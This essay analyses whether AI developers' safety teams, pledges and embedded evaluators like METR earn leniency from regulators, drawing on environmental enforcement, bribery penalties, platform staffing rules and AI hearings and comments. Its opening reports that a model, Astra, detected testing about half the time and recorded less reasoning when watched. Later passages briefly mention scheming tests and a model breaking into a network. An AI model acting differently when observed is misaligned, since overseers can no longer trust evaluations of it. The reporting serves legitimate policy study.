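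The weight a safety finding carries is clearest when the finding is inconvenient. Researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell it was being tested around half the time, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that they told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The company had paused a major training run over the summer, so it doesn't ignore safety altogether, but an official who knew only about the pause would have overestimated what testers could prevent.

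### Written pledges and published work

A written pledge is easier to check than a headcount, because anyone can compare two versions of a document. In 2023, Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to defining its fourth safety level before any model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023.

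Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

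A serious argument for such conditions is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take its place at the frontier. But the conditions also make the pledge harder to enforce. Under the old pledge, anyone who knew that Anthropic's safeguards had fallen short could have checked whether it paused. To check the new one, an official would also have to know how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends on unreleased models that companies keep secret. Even so, Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after weakening the pledge, so a policy's wording may be a poor guide to what a company does.

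Published research gives officials something closer to evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. The tests included jailbreaks, hallucination (confident false statements) and scheming, and OpenAI presented the exercise as the first of its kind. As competitors, the companies had reason to find faults in each other's models, and the models were public, so other researchers could run their own tests. An exercise like this would not have covered the models or test environments involved in the most serious incidents of 2026, because outsiders could not access them.

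Risk reports give more detail about a company's internal affairs, but the company writes them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies what AI systems can do, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic's argument was weak even though the company had the staff to write a long report and was willing to let outsiders criticise it.

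thezvi values these reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies. He doubts, however, that a law could specify one that a reluctant developer couldn't game. Anthropic itself, he notes, wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it.

Outside grades, such as those in the Future of Life Institute's index, combine many such signs. A company's risk assessment score may not reflect the size of its safety team. A grade is probably more useful to an official than a headcount, but reviewers can still judge only what they can see.

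### Evaluators inside the company

One way around this problem is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

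Control over publication was harder to settle. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable power over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same information can be both commercially valuable and essential for judging a risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes an agreement under which Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

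Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest, and evaluators in the other two have weaker rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A legislator who hears that a company has "independent evaluators" therefore needs to know which tier they are in.

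Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for independence would exclude evaluators who own its shares or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators must find other funding for work that becomes more expensive as the company grows, although Anthropic supplies the offices and equipment. Because the arrangement is voluntary, an evaluator that wants to keep its access also has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

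METR reported its first major findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation that must have begun well before the October announcement. It examined internal data and interviewed staff to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the estimate drew on models Anthropic had not released. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, which are open to some of METR's objections to Anthropic's survey in May, but the main estimate did not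 depend on it.

The investigation let outsiders check what Anthropic had said about itself. About six weeks earlier, the company had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the new findings with Anthropic's own policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". He also reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Officials could read those conclusions but could not check all the reasons for them.

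The small number of evaluators also limits what outsiders can see. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

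METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving, not how many safety staff the company has or whether managers listen to them. Evaluators with this kind of access could study both, for instance by counting the people on safety projects in January and again in June, or by following a sample of internal warnings to see which ones changed a decision. Until somebody publishes such figures, a senator comparing two developers has to rely on estimates from LinkedIn and what the companies choose to announce.

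## Experiments, statistics and enforcement criteria from other industries

Older industries have better records for studying whether officials treat responsible-looking companies differently. American environmental regulators log their inspections, prosecutors announce settlements and congressional committees publish witness lists. The studies examine voluntary programmes, social responsibility ratings and consumer boycotts, but they don't count safety staff, and a safety team is only one of several things that could make an AI developer look responsible. Prosecutors' guidance and social media regulation address staffing directly, because officials there have written down what they expect of companies or demanded figures from them.

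### Support for a law

Experiments give the cleanest evidence on whether a company's voluntary measures forestall regulation, because the researchers decide who hears about those measures. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, all of whom often demand environmental rules. Information about even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation.

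The officials' response is the most relevant to an AI developer, because an official who loses interest in a bill may stop drafting it, while a voter's loss of interest only slightly weakens the campaign for it. Writing for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra gave the example of stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply and may keep a government from imposing a tax.

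How much one company can achieve alone is less certain. The 2017 working-paper version of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports the effect only when nearly all companies in an industry joined, while the published article describes it as strongest when all of them did. A single developer with a large safety team would do nothing to hold off a law under the first wording but might help slightly under the second, though its competitors would share the benefit.

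Survey experiments also leave out most of politics, because participants read about a programme and answer a few questions without hearing from campaigners who would point out its gaps. Environmental programmes usually concern pollution, which people can picture falling by some amount, whereas a safety team is an input, and nobody can say how much danger another 50 researchers remove. It would be a stretch to assume that hiring them has the same effect on officials as promising to cut emissions.

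Voluntary measures can even increase demand for a law. When a company changes its practices, some people conclude that the problem is under control, but others may notice the problem for the first time. In other experiments, announcing changes to corporate practices could raise public support for laws requiring them, although the effect depended on people's politics. An AI company that expands its safety team and explains why could therefore persuade some legislators that its models are dangerous enough to regulate.

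### Access to policymakers

A reputation for responsibility may also help a company gain access to policymakers. Werner (2015), in *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, argues that policymakers use a company's "sociopolitical reputation" as a shortcut when they decide whom to let into the policy process. He measures this reputation by how much people think the company engages in socially responsible practices. He expected a stronger reputation to bring more access, with the size of the effect depending on the company's existing political activity and the policymaker's party. If he is right, a respected safety team might help a developer more with one party than with the other, or have a different effect once the company employs many lobbyists.

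*What CSR means to policymakers and how this effects firms' political access*, from the Journal of Management Studies, describes corporate social responsibility as a possible "access good", something relevant that a company offers political actors in exchange for access, much as it might offer technical advice. The evidence is still limited. In *In Good Company?*, a study of political access in Britain, Kollman and Favotto note that research has given only limited attention to reputation as a reason why some companies gain access and others don't.

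Comparing companies with good and bad reputations can also mislead, because a rich company can afford both charitable projects and lobbyists. A sudden loss of reputation allows a better comparison, because the company's size and lobbying operation will be much the same a month later. McDonnell and Werner (2016) used consumer boycotts to make this comparison in *Blacklisted Businesses*. They found that after a boycott, politicians refunded a larger proportion of the company's campaign contributions, and the company received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts.

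Refunds are a revealing measure because they cost the politician money. In *Q&A*, an interview with Werner, Brooks recalls that politicians stopped cashing BP's campaign cheques when the company faced boycotts after an oil rig caught fire. Knowledge at Wharton, introducing an interview with McDonnell, adds that politicians are especially careful in an election year to keep their distance from companies that seem less than honest. McDonnell and Werner also examined whether the disruption depended on the boycott's media attention, the disputed issue's political importance and the company's status.

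Voters, journalists and rivals can look up all three outcomes. Brooks writes that boycotts can make politicians back away from a business "at least publicly", and a legislator who returns a cheque may still take the company's calls. After a scandal over an AI developer's safety team, its executives could be welcomed at fewer hearings without much change in what its lobbyists hear or say in private.

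Activists usually call a boycott because they think the company has done something wrong, and politicians may be reacting to the same conduct rather than to the boycott. McDonnell and Werner also didn't measure changes in rules. Their study is good evidence that a company can lose public access when its reputation falls, but it provides little evidence about whether the company loses influence.

### Inspections and enforcement

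Researchers can study leniency more closely in environmental enforcement, because they can count inspections. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. A company joined by filing a plan, and more than 82 percent of participants named specific targets. But the targets were not legally enforceable, and companies were free to renege, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, of which 1,294 joined. It described participation as "enforcement neutral", so joining should not have affected how inspectors treated a company.

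Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested that claim. They followed 1,257 facilities belonging to 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995 and collected records of inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act. An enforcement action could be anything from a notice of violation to criminal charges. The simplest comparison is the share of facilities that had at least one inspection or enforcement action in a given year:

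| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected, 1989–91 | 32.3% | 25.4% |
| Inspected, 1992–95 | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action, 1989–91 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Enforcement action, 1992–95 | 7.5% | 10.6% |

Inspections became less common at participants' facilities and more common elsewhere, a relative fall of about five percentage points. Enforcement actions became more common in both groups, but the increase was about two points smaller among participants, a difference that could be due to chance.

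Participating companies averaged about 34,000 employees, compared with 5,000 at the others, and inspectors had visited them much more often before the programme began. Innes and Sam therefore adjusted for company size, past releases, earlier violations, local air quality and many other differences. They estimated that by 1995, participation had reduced a facility's chance of an inspection by 26 percent and its chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent. In a typical year, about 30 of every 100 facilities were inspected and 7 faced an enforcement action, so the estimates amount to roughly eight fewer facilities inspected and three fewer facing enforcement for every 100 that took part.

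Participants were also polluting less, which could itself lead to fewer inspections. Innes and Sam held each facility's earlier releases constant, so the 26 percent drop in inspections excludes that effect, which they separately calculated at about another 6 percent. Regulators seem to have rewarded companies for taking part, in addition to any reward for polluting less.

Whether the companies deserved the reward depends on what they did after joining. Innes and Sam estimated that participation cut releases by more than 45 percent of participants' average emissions in 1990, mostly in the first year. They think the planning and auditing involved made it cheaper for companies to reduce pollution, which would make leniency a sensible exchange. But they also cite Vidovic and Khanna, who argued in 2007 that the programme's effect on pollution disappears after accounting for general changes over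 time. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, regulators may have been lenient in return for a plan that changed very little. An AI regulator that went easier on a company with a large safety team would run the same risk.

A company that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join the programme. Innes and Sam read this as evidence that companies joined because they expected relief. But companies that joined after an unusually bad period with inspectors might have had a quieter one next anyway, which could also explain the relief. Innes and Sam found no statistical evidence that hidden differences between participants and non-participants explained their results on inspections and enforcement, but they couldn't assign companies to the programme at random. The estimated effect on enforcement actions was clear in 1992 and 1995 but not in 1993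 or 1994. Before any adjustment, average inspections per facility rose by about the same amount in both groups, which Innes and Sam attribute to greater scrutiny of large companies under the Clinton administration.

Companies may also have joined to head off new regulation. Participation was higher in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members per head, at least up to a point. Innes and Sam take this as some support for that motive, since a campaign for tighter rules is more likely to succeed where the group has a strong membership. The programme could thus help a company by weakening demand for new rules as well as by softening enforcement of existing ones.

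Other programmes made the exchange explicit. Members of the EPA's Performance Track could report less often, hold more flexible air permits and receive faster reviews of their water discharge applications. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Program from routine inspections if they have comprehensive safety management systems and keep injury rates low. The injury requirement makes it harder to qualify with paperwork alone. AI regulators would find that requirement difficult to copy, because serious incidents are rare and a low count may mean only that a company hasn't looked for them.

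In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when promises to self-regulate lead to real changes, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

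Together with the 33/50 results, these findings present a problem for regulators. Companies with recent enforcement trouble were the most eager to join 33/50, but a bad record is a reason to doubt a promise. Regulators then appear to have rewarded participants with fewer inspections, although close surveillance helps make companies keep such promises. If an AI agency relaxed its checks on a developer because of its safety team, the developer could have less reason to listen to that team.

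### Penalties after an offence

Bribery settlements are an unusual test of the effect of a company's reputation because prosecutors shouldn't consider it. A customer might prefer a socially responsible company because its products seem better or because buying from it feels like giving to charity, but neither reason applies to a prosecutor. If responsible companies still pay less, the likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of a company on one matter affects judgement of it on another.

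Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies with better social responsibility ratings paid about $2 million less in fines. But the ratings did not correlate with the characteristics of the bribes or with how far the companies cooperated, the only two things that Hong and Liskovich argue should determine the penalty. They also considered whether a conflict of interest among prosecutors explained the lower fines, and judged a halo effect more likely.

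Responsible companies may have paid smaller fines because their bribes were less serious in ways that the data don't record. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) tries to account for this by using the number of pages in the legal code of the state where each company had its headquarters. This method assumes that the length of a state's laws is related to companies' social responsibility ratings and is connected to penalties for foreign bribery only through those ratings. The paper estimates that responsible companies received penalties $14.3 million, or 65 percent, lower than otherwise similar companies. These figures imply a penalty of about $22 million without a reputation for responsibility and less than $8 million with one.

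The direction of this result is more believable than its size. If responsible companies received smaller penalties only because their bribery was less serious, the correction should have shrunk the estimate, but the 2019 figure is about seven times the 2015 figure. Changes in the method or the sample may explain the increase. The page counts could also affect penalties in other ways, for example if companies in heavily regulated states hire better lawyers, although Hong and colleagues report a check that supports their assumption. Even a much smaller effect would matter to a company negotiating a settlement.

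The prosecutors in the bribery cases already had evidence of a specific offence, but the cases suggest that a company's reputation can still count when lawyers on both sides bargain over a penalty. In theory, officials should learn so much about a company from a known accident that its reputation adds little. If reputation also counts in penalty negotiations with AI developers, a well-regarded safety team might help a developer most after an incident, such as one of its models breaking into someone's network.

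The employment cases that Edelman and her colleagues studied are closer to safety staffing in one respect than the broad ratings Hong and his co-authors used, because judges in those cases deferred to particular offices and procedures inside a company. But if employers' grievance procedures really improved over the same decades, judges may have had good reason to give them more weight. A count of court opinions can't easily distinguish justified deference from misplaced trust.

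### Staffing in written enforcement criteria

*Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, published by the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, helps prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, what penalty to seek and whether to impose further compliance duties. Under the September 2024 version, prosecutors consider whether compliance staff, the employees who keep a company within the law, have enough seniority, money and access to data, and whether they can go directly to the board. Prosecutors also ask how many compliance staff leave, how the team's resources compare with those of the rest of the business, and whether a compliance objection has ever stopped or changed a deal.

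These questions cover a team's size, stability and credibility. Prosecutors can demand documents and interview staff, so the answers are more reliable than a company's public statements. But the guidance sets no minimum team size and gives no formula for combining the answers. A company therefore can't predict how much a well-funded team will help it, and outsiders can't measure the effect afterwards.

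Under US federal sentencing guidelines, judges calculate a "culpability score" for a convicted organisation, starting from five points, and subtract three if it had an effective compliance programme. For a base fine of $10 million, lowering the score from five to two reduces the fine range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received this reduction.

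Compliance staff may still be useful to a company despite that record. Prosecutors may have declined to charge companies with good programmes, so those companies would never reach sentencing. A conviction is also some evidence that the programme failed. Still, a convicted company can realistically expect much less than the written reward for a good programme.

European law goes further by requiring some staffing. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources. Its head reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without that body's approval. The platforms must also publish reports twice a year on their content moderators, including their qualifications and how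 many work in each official EU language.

The European Commission has used those reports to question X, formerly Twitter. In May 2024 it demanded information from the company after the platform's own figures showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20 percent in about five months and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7. The law sets no minimum number of moderators, so the cut was not automatically a breach. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not over the staff cuts.

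Australia's eSafety Commissioner obtained more detailed figures by sending X a legally binding notice in June 2023 that asked what it was doing about online hate. X's answers, published in January 2024, covered the period since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. X had cut its trust and safety staff, including contractors, by 30 percent, from 4,062 to 2,849. The number of trust and safety engineers had fallen by 80 percent, from 279 to 55, and the number of directly employed moderators had fallen from 107 to 51. Total trust and safety staffing in the Asia-Pacific region had fallen by 45 percent.

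X could have truthfully reported any of these percentages, depending on which staff it counted. The loss of engineers might matter more than the 30 percent overall loss, because engineers build the tools that moderators use. The Commissioner also obtained figures showing that X had become 20 percent slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75 percent slower for hateful direct messages. The timing fits the staff cuts, but X also changed its policies in the same period, which could have affected its response times.

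In October 2023 the Commissioner fined X A$610,500 for failing to fully answer an earlier notice about child sexual exploitation. The questions X did not fully answer included how many safety and policy staff remained after the takeover. X challenged the fine, and an Australian federal court upheld the Commissioner's position in October 2024. Even with strong powers to demand headcounts, the Commissioner could not directly penalise a company for reducing them, although publishing the numbers exposed X to criticism from users, advertisers and other governments.

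### From factories and platforms to AI developers

The 33/50 study would be very hard to repeat on frontier developers. If a new agency inspected six developers about as often as regulators inspected the factories in that study, or 30 times a year for every 100 sites, it would carry out 1.8 inspections a year in total. If it then inspected them 26 percent less often, the reduction Innes and Sam estimated, the total would drop to 1.3, and a researcher would need decades of records to distinguish the change from chance. Evidence on AI will therefore have to come mostly from individual decisions and the reasons officials give for them.

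Forestalling regulation is easier with so few companies. Thousands of factories are hard to recruit to a programme, but six companies can sign the same document in an afternoon, as they did at the White House in September 2026. That meets the condition under which Malhotra and his co-authors found the strongest effect. But a lighter law after such an agreement would not show whether any one company's safety team had mattered.

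The effect on access is uncertain. The kind of reputational shortcut Werner describes is most useful to a policymaker who must choose among hundreds of companies, and a committee could examine six AI developers one at a time. But it would need people who can judge technical evidence, and without them it may still rely on reputation. An AI developer may also lose less access than an ordinary company when its reputation falls. A committee that stops inviting one supermarket can hear from another, but only the developer has inside knowledge of its unreleased model, so officials may have to keep listening to it even after they stop trusting it.

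The newness of AI rules matters most for enforcement. When the 33/50 programme began, regulators already had a routine of inspections under the Clean Air Act, and participants seem to have gained some relief within two years. A new AI agency has no such routine, so its early decisions about whom to inspect, and how closely, will set the normal level of scrutiny. If it starts by trusting companies with large safety teams, later researchers will have no earlier, stricter period for comparison.

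Environmental regulators could also check whether their trust was justified. American factories had to report their releases of 320 pollutants to a public database, so Innes and Sam could test whether participants polluted less after joining. No comparable measure exists for the danger of an AI model, so an official who goes easier on a well-staffed developer would have to rely heavily on what the developer reports.

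The Justice Department's questions need much less adaptation. Prosecutors can already ask them of an AI company under criminal investigation, and a regulator could ask nearly the same questions about safety staff, such as how many left in the past year and which models were delayed because of their findings. Legislators could also require regular staffing reports like those under the DSA, with separate figures for researchers, security engineers and contractors. The eSafety case suggests also reporting how long a company takes to act on internal warnings, since responses can slow even if the team stays the same size.

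## Studies of hearings, public comments and expert interviews on AI policy

Direct studies of AI policy rely on less exact material than inspection logs: interviews with people who watch companies lobby, hearing transcripts, counts of the sources in public comments, and companies' writing about their own safety work. None of these studies separates safety staff from a company's other employees, but they do bear on whether AI companies influence officials through technical expertise at all. If companies don't, a safety team's knowledge will do little to help their lobbyists.

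### Expertise among other channels

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people at advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

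| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | Fund research and form university partnerships | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Rely on technical expertise or social prestige | 7 |
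| Influence over the media | Pay for content, co-host events and build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking engagements | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

The category that covers technical expertise also covers the social prestige of well-known executives, so at most seven interviews raised expertise under that heading. Expertise can also help a company use other channels of influence. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue "in the … technical weeds", and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. Nine interviews raised information management, which usually meant withholding information. One example was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A company can therefore benefit from knowing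 things that officials don't, whereas in the theory of lobbying as a subsidy it benefits by sharing what it knows.

Expertise may matter even less for getting a meeting. One interviewee said that elected officials feel they have to meet with lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. If so, a company would get a meeting whether or not it had a safety team.

The closest example to a safety team in these interviews comes from the cryptocurrency industry. The former staffer recalled a congressional hearing to which an exchange sent employees who had previously held senior government posts preventing cybercrime. They gave the committee "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company. An AI developer could do the same with a respected biosecurity researcher, and legislators would have trouble separating the help from the lobbying. The staffer's account doesn't show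 whether the exchange benefited.

The table counts the interviews in which each channel came up, but doesn't measure how well the channels work. The list may have reminded interviewees of channels they wouldn't have mentioned unprompted, and Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through personal referrals. They also excluded influence that might benefit the public, so an interviewee who had seen a safety team improve a bill had little reason to mention it. The interviews also provide little evidence about leniency, because no American, British or EU authority was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

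Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. They worried more about weak rules than about strict ones designed to shut out competitors. By contrast, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

### Who speaks at hearings

Hearing records show whom legislators invited, whereas interviewees could only describe access from memory. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

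OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives, Altman and Amodei, testified, as did Microsoft's president and Nvidia's chief scientist. Judging by the titles Leach lists, none of the 21 witnesses was working on a frontier developer's safety team at the time. IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, came closest, but IBM was not a frontier developer. Witnesses at the last hearing, on insiders' perspectives, included a former OpenAI technical employee and a former Google AI researcher. Serving safety staff may have prepared the executives' testimony or briefed Senate aides, but a witness list would not show this.

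Leach lists eight of the 21 participants as belonging to the technology industry alone and three more as partly in it, although she writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". One of those three, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so a link to the industry does not reliably show what a witness wanted.

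Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three assumptions. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. The second assumption was that nobody can stop AI's development, and the third was that American companies' AI supports American values and has to stay ahead of China's.

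The order of events fits industry influence in the cancer example, but not in every example. Leach quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle and Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Booker may have picked up the idea from the industry earlier, or both men may have used a common phrase. Leach coded the transcripts alone and looked specifically for ideas rooted in industry thinking or in older visions of technological progress. She did not measure how often each idea appeared or what senators believed beforehand. Her reading is good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but it can't establish who persuaded whom.

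If these assumptions did shape policy, safety staff were probably not the reason. An executive whose company employs no safety researchers can still say that AI will cure diseases, that it is unstoppable and that America must lead, and every developer would benefit if senators believed these claims.

The second hearing also shows that access can bring little influence. Two of its three witnesses, Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for a pause. Blumenthal acknowledged at the hearing that some experts wanted one but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Both witnesses were independent scientists with long records in the field, yet being invited to testify did not win them the chair's support for a pause. A company's own safety staff would have had the added problem that their employer had a stake in the answer.

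### Evidence in public comments

Companies can also submit technical evidence to federal agencies, which generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. A company with many researchers could exploit this by submitting so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture".

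In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied public comments on American AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) at ten federal agencies. After removing very short comments, mass mailings and unusable files, they had 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited. About four in five of the citations it found were correct when checked against comments labelled by hand.

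A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from civil society groups and universities cited more than nine, which is 2.3 and 2.4 times as many, respectively. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did and emphasized legal and government documents.

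Companies don't seem to gain influence by overwhelming officials with research. Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any group except individuals, and only one of the 17 interviewees raised information overload as a channel of influence.

This study could still miss some kinds of flooding. Tran and colleagues held length constant, so they measured how densely a comment cites sources and would not detect a company that sent many more pages. They also discarded attached reports, where a developer might put a long safety study. A developer can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and this may be the information officials most want from it.

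Published safety research would be most visible where companies cite their own papers. Tran and colleagues found 117 such citations from businesses, about one for every six business comments. Of these, 75 (64.1 percent) were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. Preprints made up 48.6 percent of self-citations by civil society groups and 38.5 percent of those by universities.

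Tran and colleagues present that comparison as exploratory, and 117 citations is a small sample. Preprints are also normal in AI research, and made up 41.9 percent of all the research citations in the comments. After adjusting for differences between organisations and comments, businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite preprints overall. In the paper's figures, businesses' own papers made up 15.6 percent of the research they cited, compared with 40.3 percent for universities. This contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often.

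The main analysis also treats businesses as one group, so its averages would hide any difference in how, for example, a frontier developer that publishes a lot of safety research and a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications comment. Self-citation varied far more between individual organisations than between types of organisation. Just 38 commenters, ten of them businesses, made more than half of all citations to their own material, including websites. A search for an effect of safety research could start with those ten businesses.

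This study doesn't show whether citing more evidence helps, because Tran and colleagues didn't measure the comments' effect on regulators and many of the proposals had not led to a rule. Analysing comments also misses private meetings, although interviewees named advocacy as an important channel in 13 of the 17 interviews. The earlier research they review covers other federal rules and has mixed findings. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often acknowledged a comment to build a record they could defend in court.

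If businesses have more influence than can be explained by the evidence they cite, officials must be responding to something else. Tran and colleagues suggest that commenters who cite little may be relying on assertion or on their own authority. Such a company needs officials to trust it, and a respected safety team could help it earn that trust. But officials may also listen because the company is large, or because only the company knows how its product works.

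### Safety work as a reason not to regulate

A company's safety work may affect regulation even if no official reads the research, because the company can cite the work as a reason to delay legislation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that AI companies do this. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's description of how companies can use software to reduce the burden that laws place on them. Software can help a company avoid existing rules or, in Yew and Judge's extension, shape future ones. They put alignment techniques and tests of AI models in the second category.

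Yew and Judge argue that AI companies describe the science of testing models in two ways that support each other. When companies present their frontier safety frameworks, they call the tests rigorous. Anthropic's framework, for example, describes them as "strong evidence" of a model's skill. When legislators propose binding rules, companies call the science too young. Amodei wrote in 2024, about a California safety bill, that the science's "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In Yew and Judge's account, the tests' immaturity is a reason for governments and universities to help improve them. Their involvement makes the tests look more credible, which makes voluntary frameworks look sufficient.

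Yew and Judge argue that alignment techniques in which one AI system supervises another can make safety appear automatic, so officials may see less need for people to check it. In one example, documents from the European Parliament's archive unit stated that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, "ensures" that the model obeys them. The archive unit accepted a strong safety claim, but it doesn't write or enforce AI rules.

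Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had similar concerns. One said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set "the agenda for regulation". Another said that companies pick out examples of responsible practice partly to suggest that government has less need to intervene. If they are right, safety staff help prevent or delay laws by making a company's voluntary policies believable.

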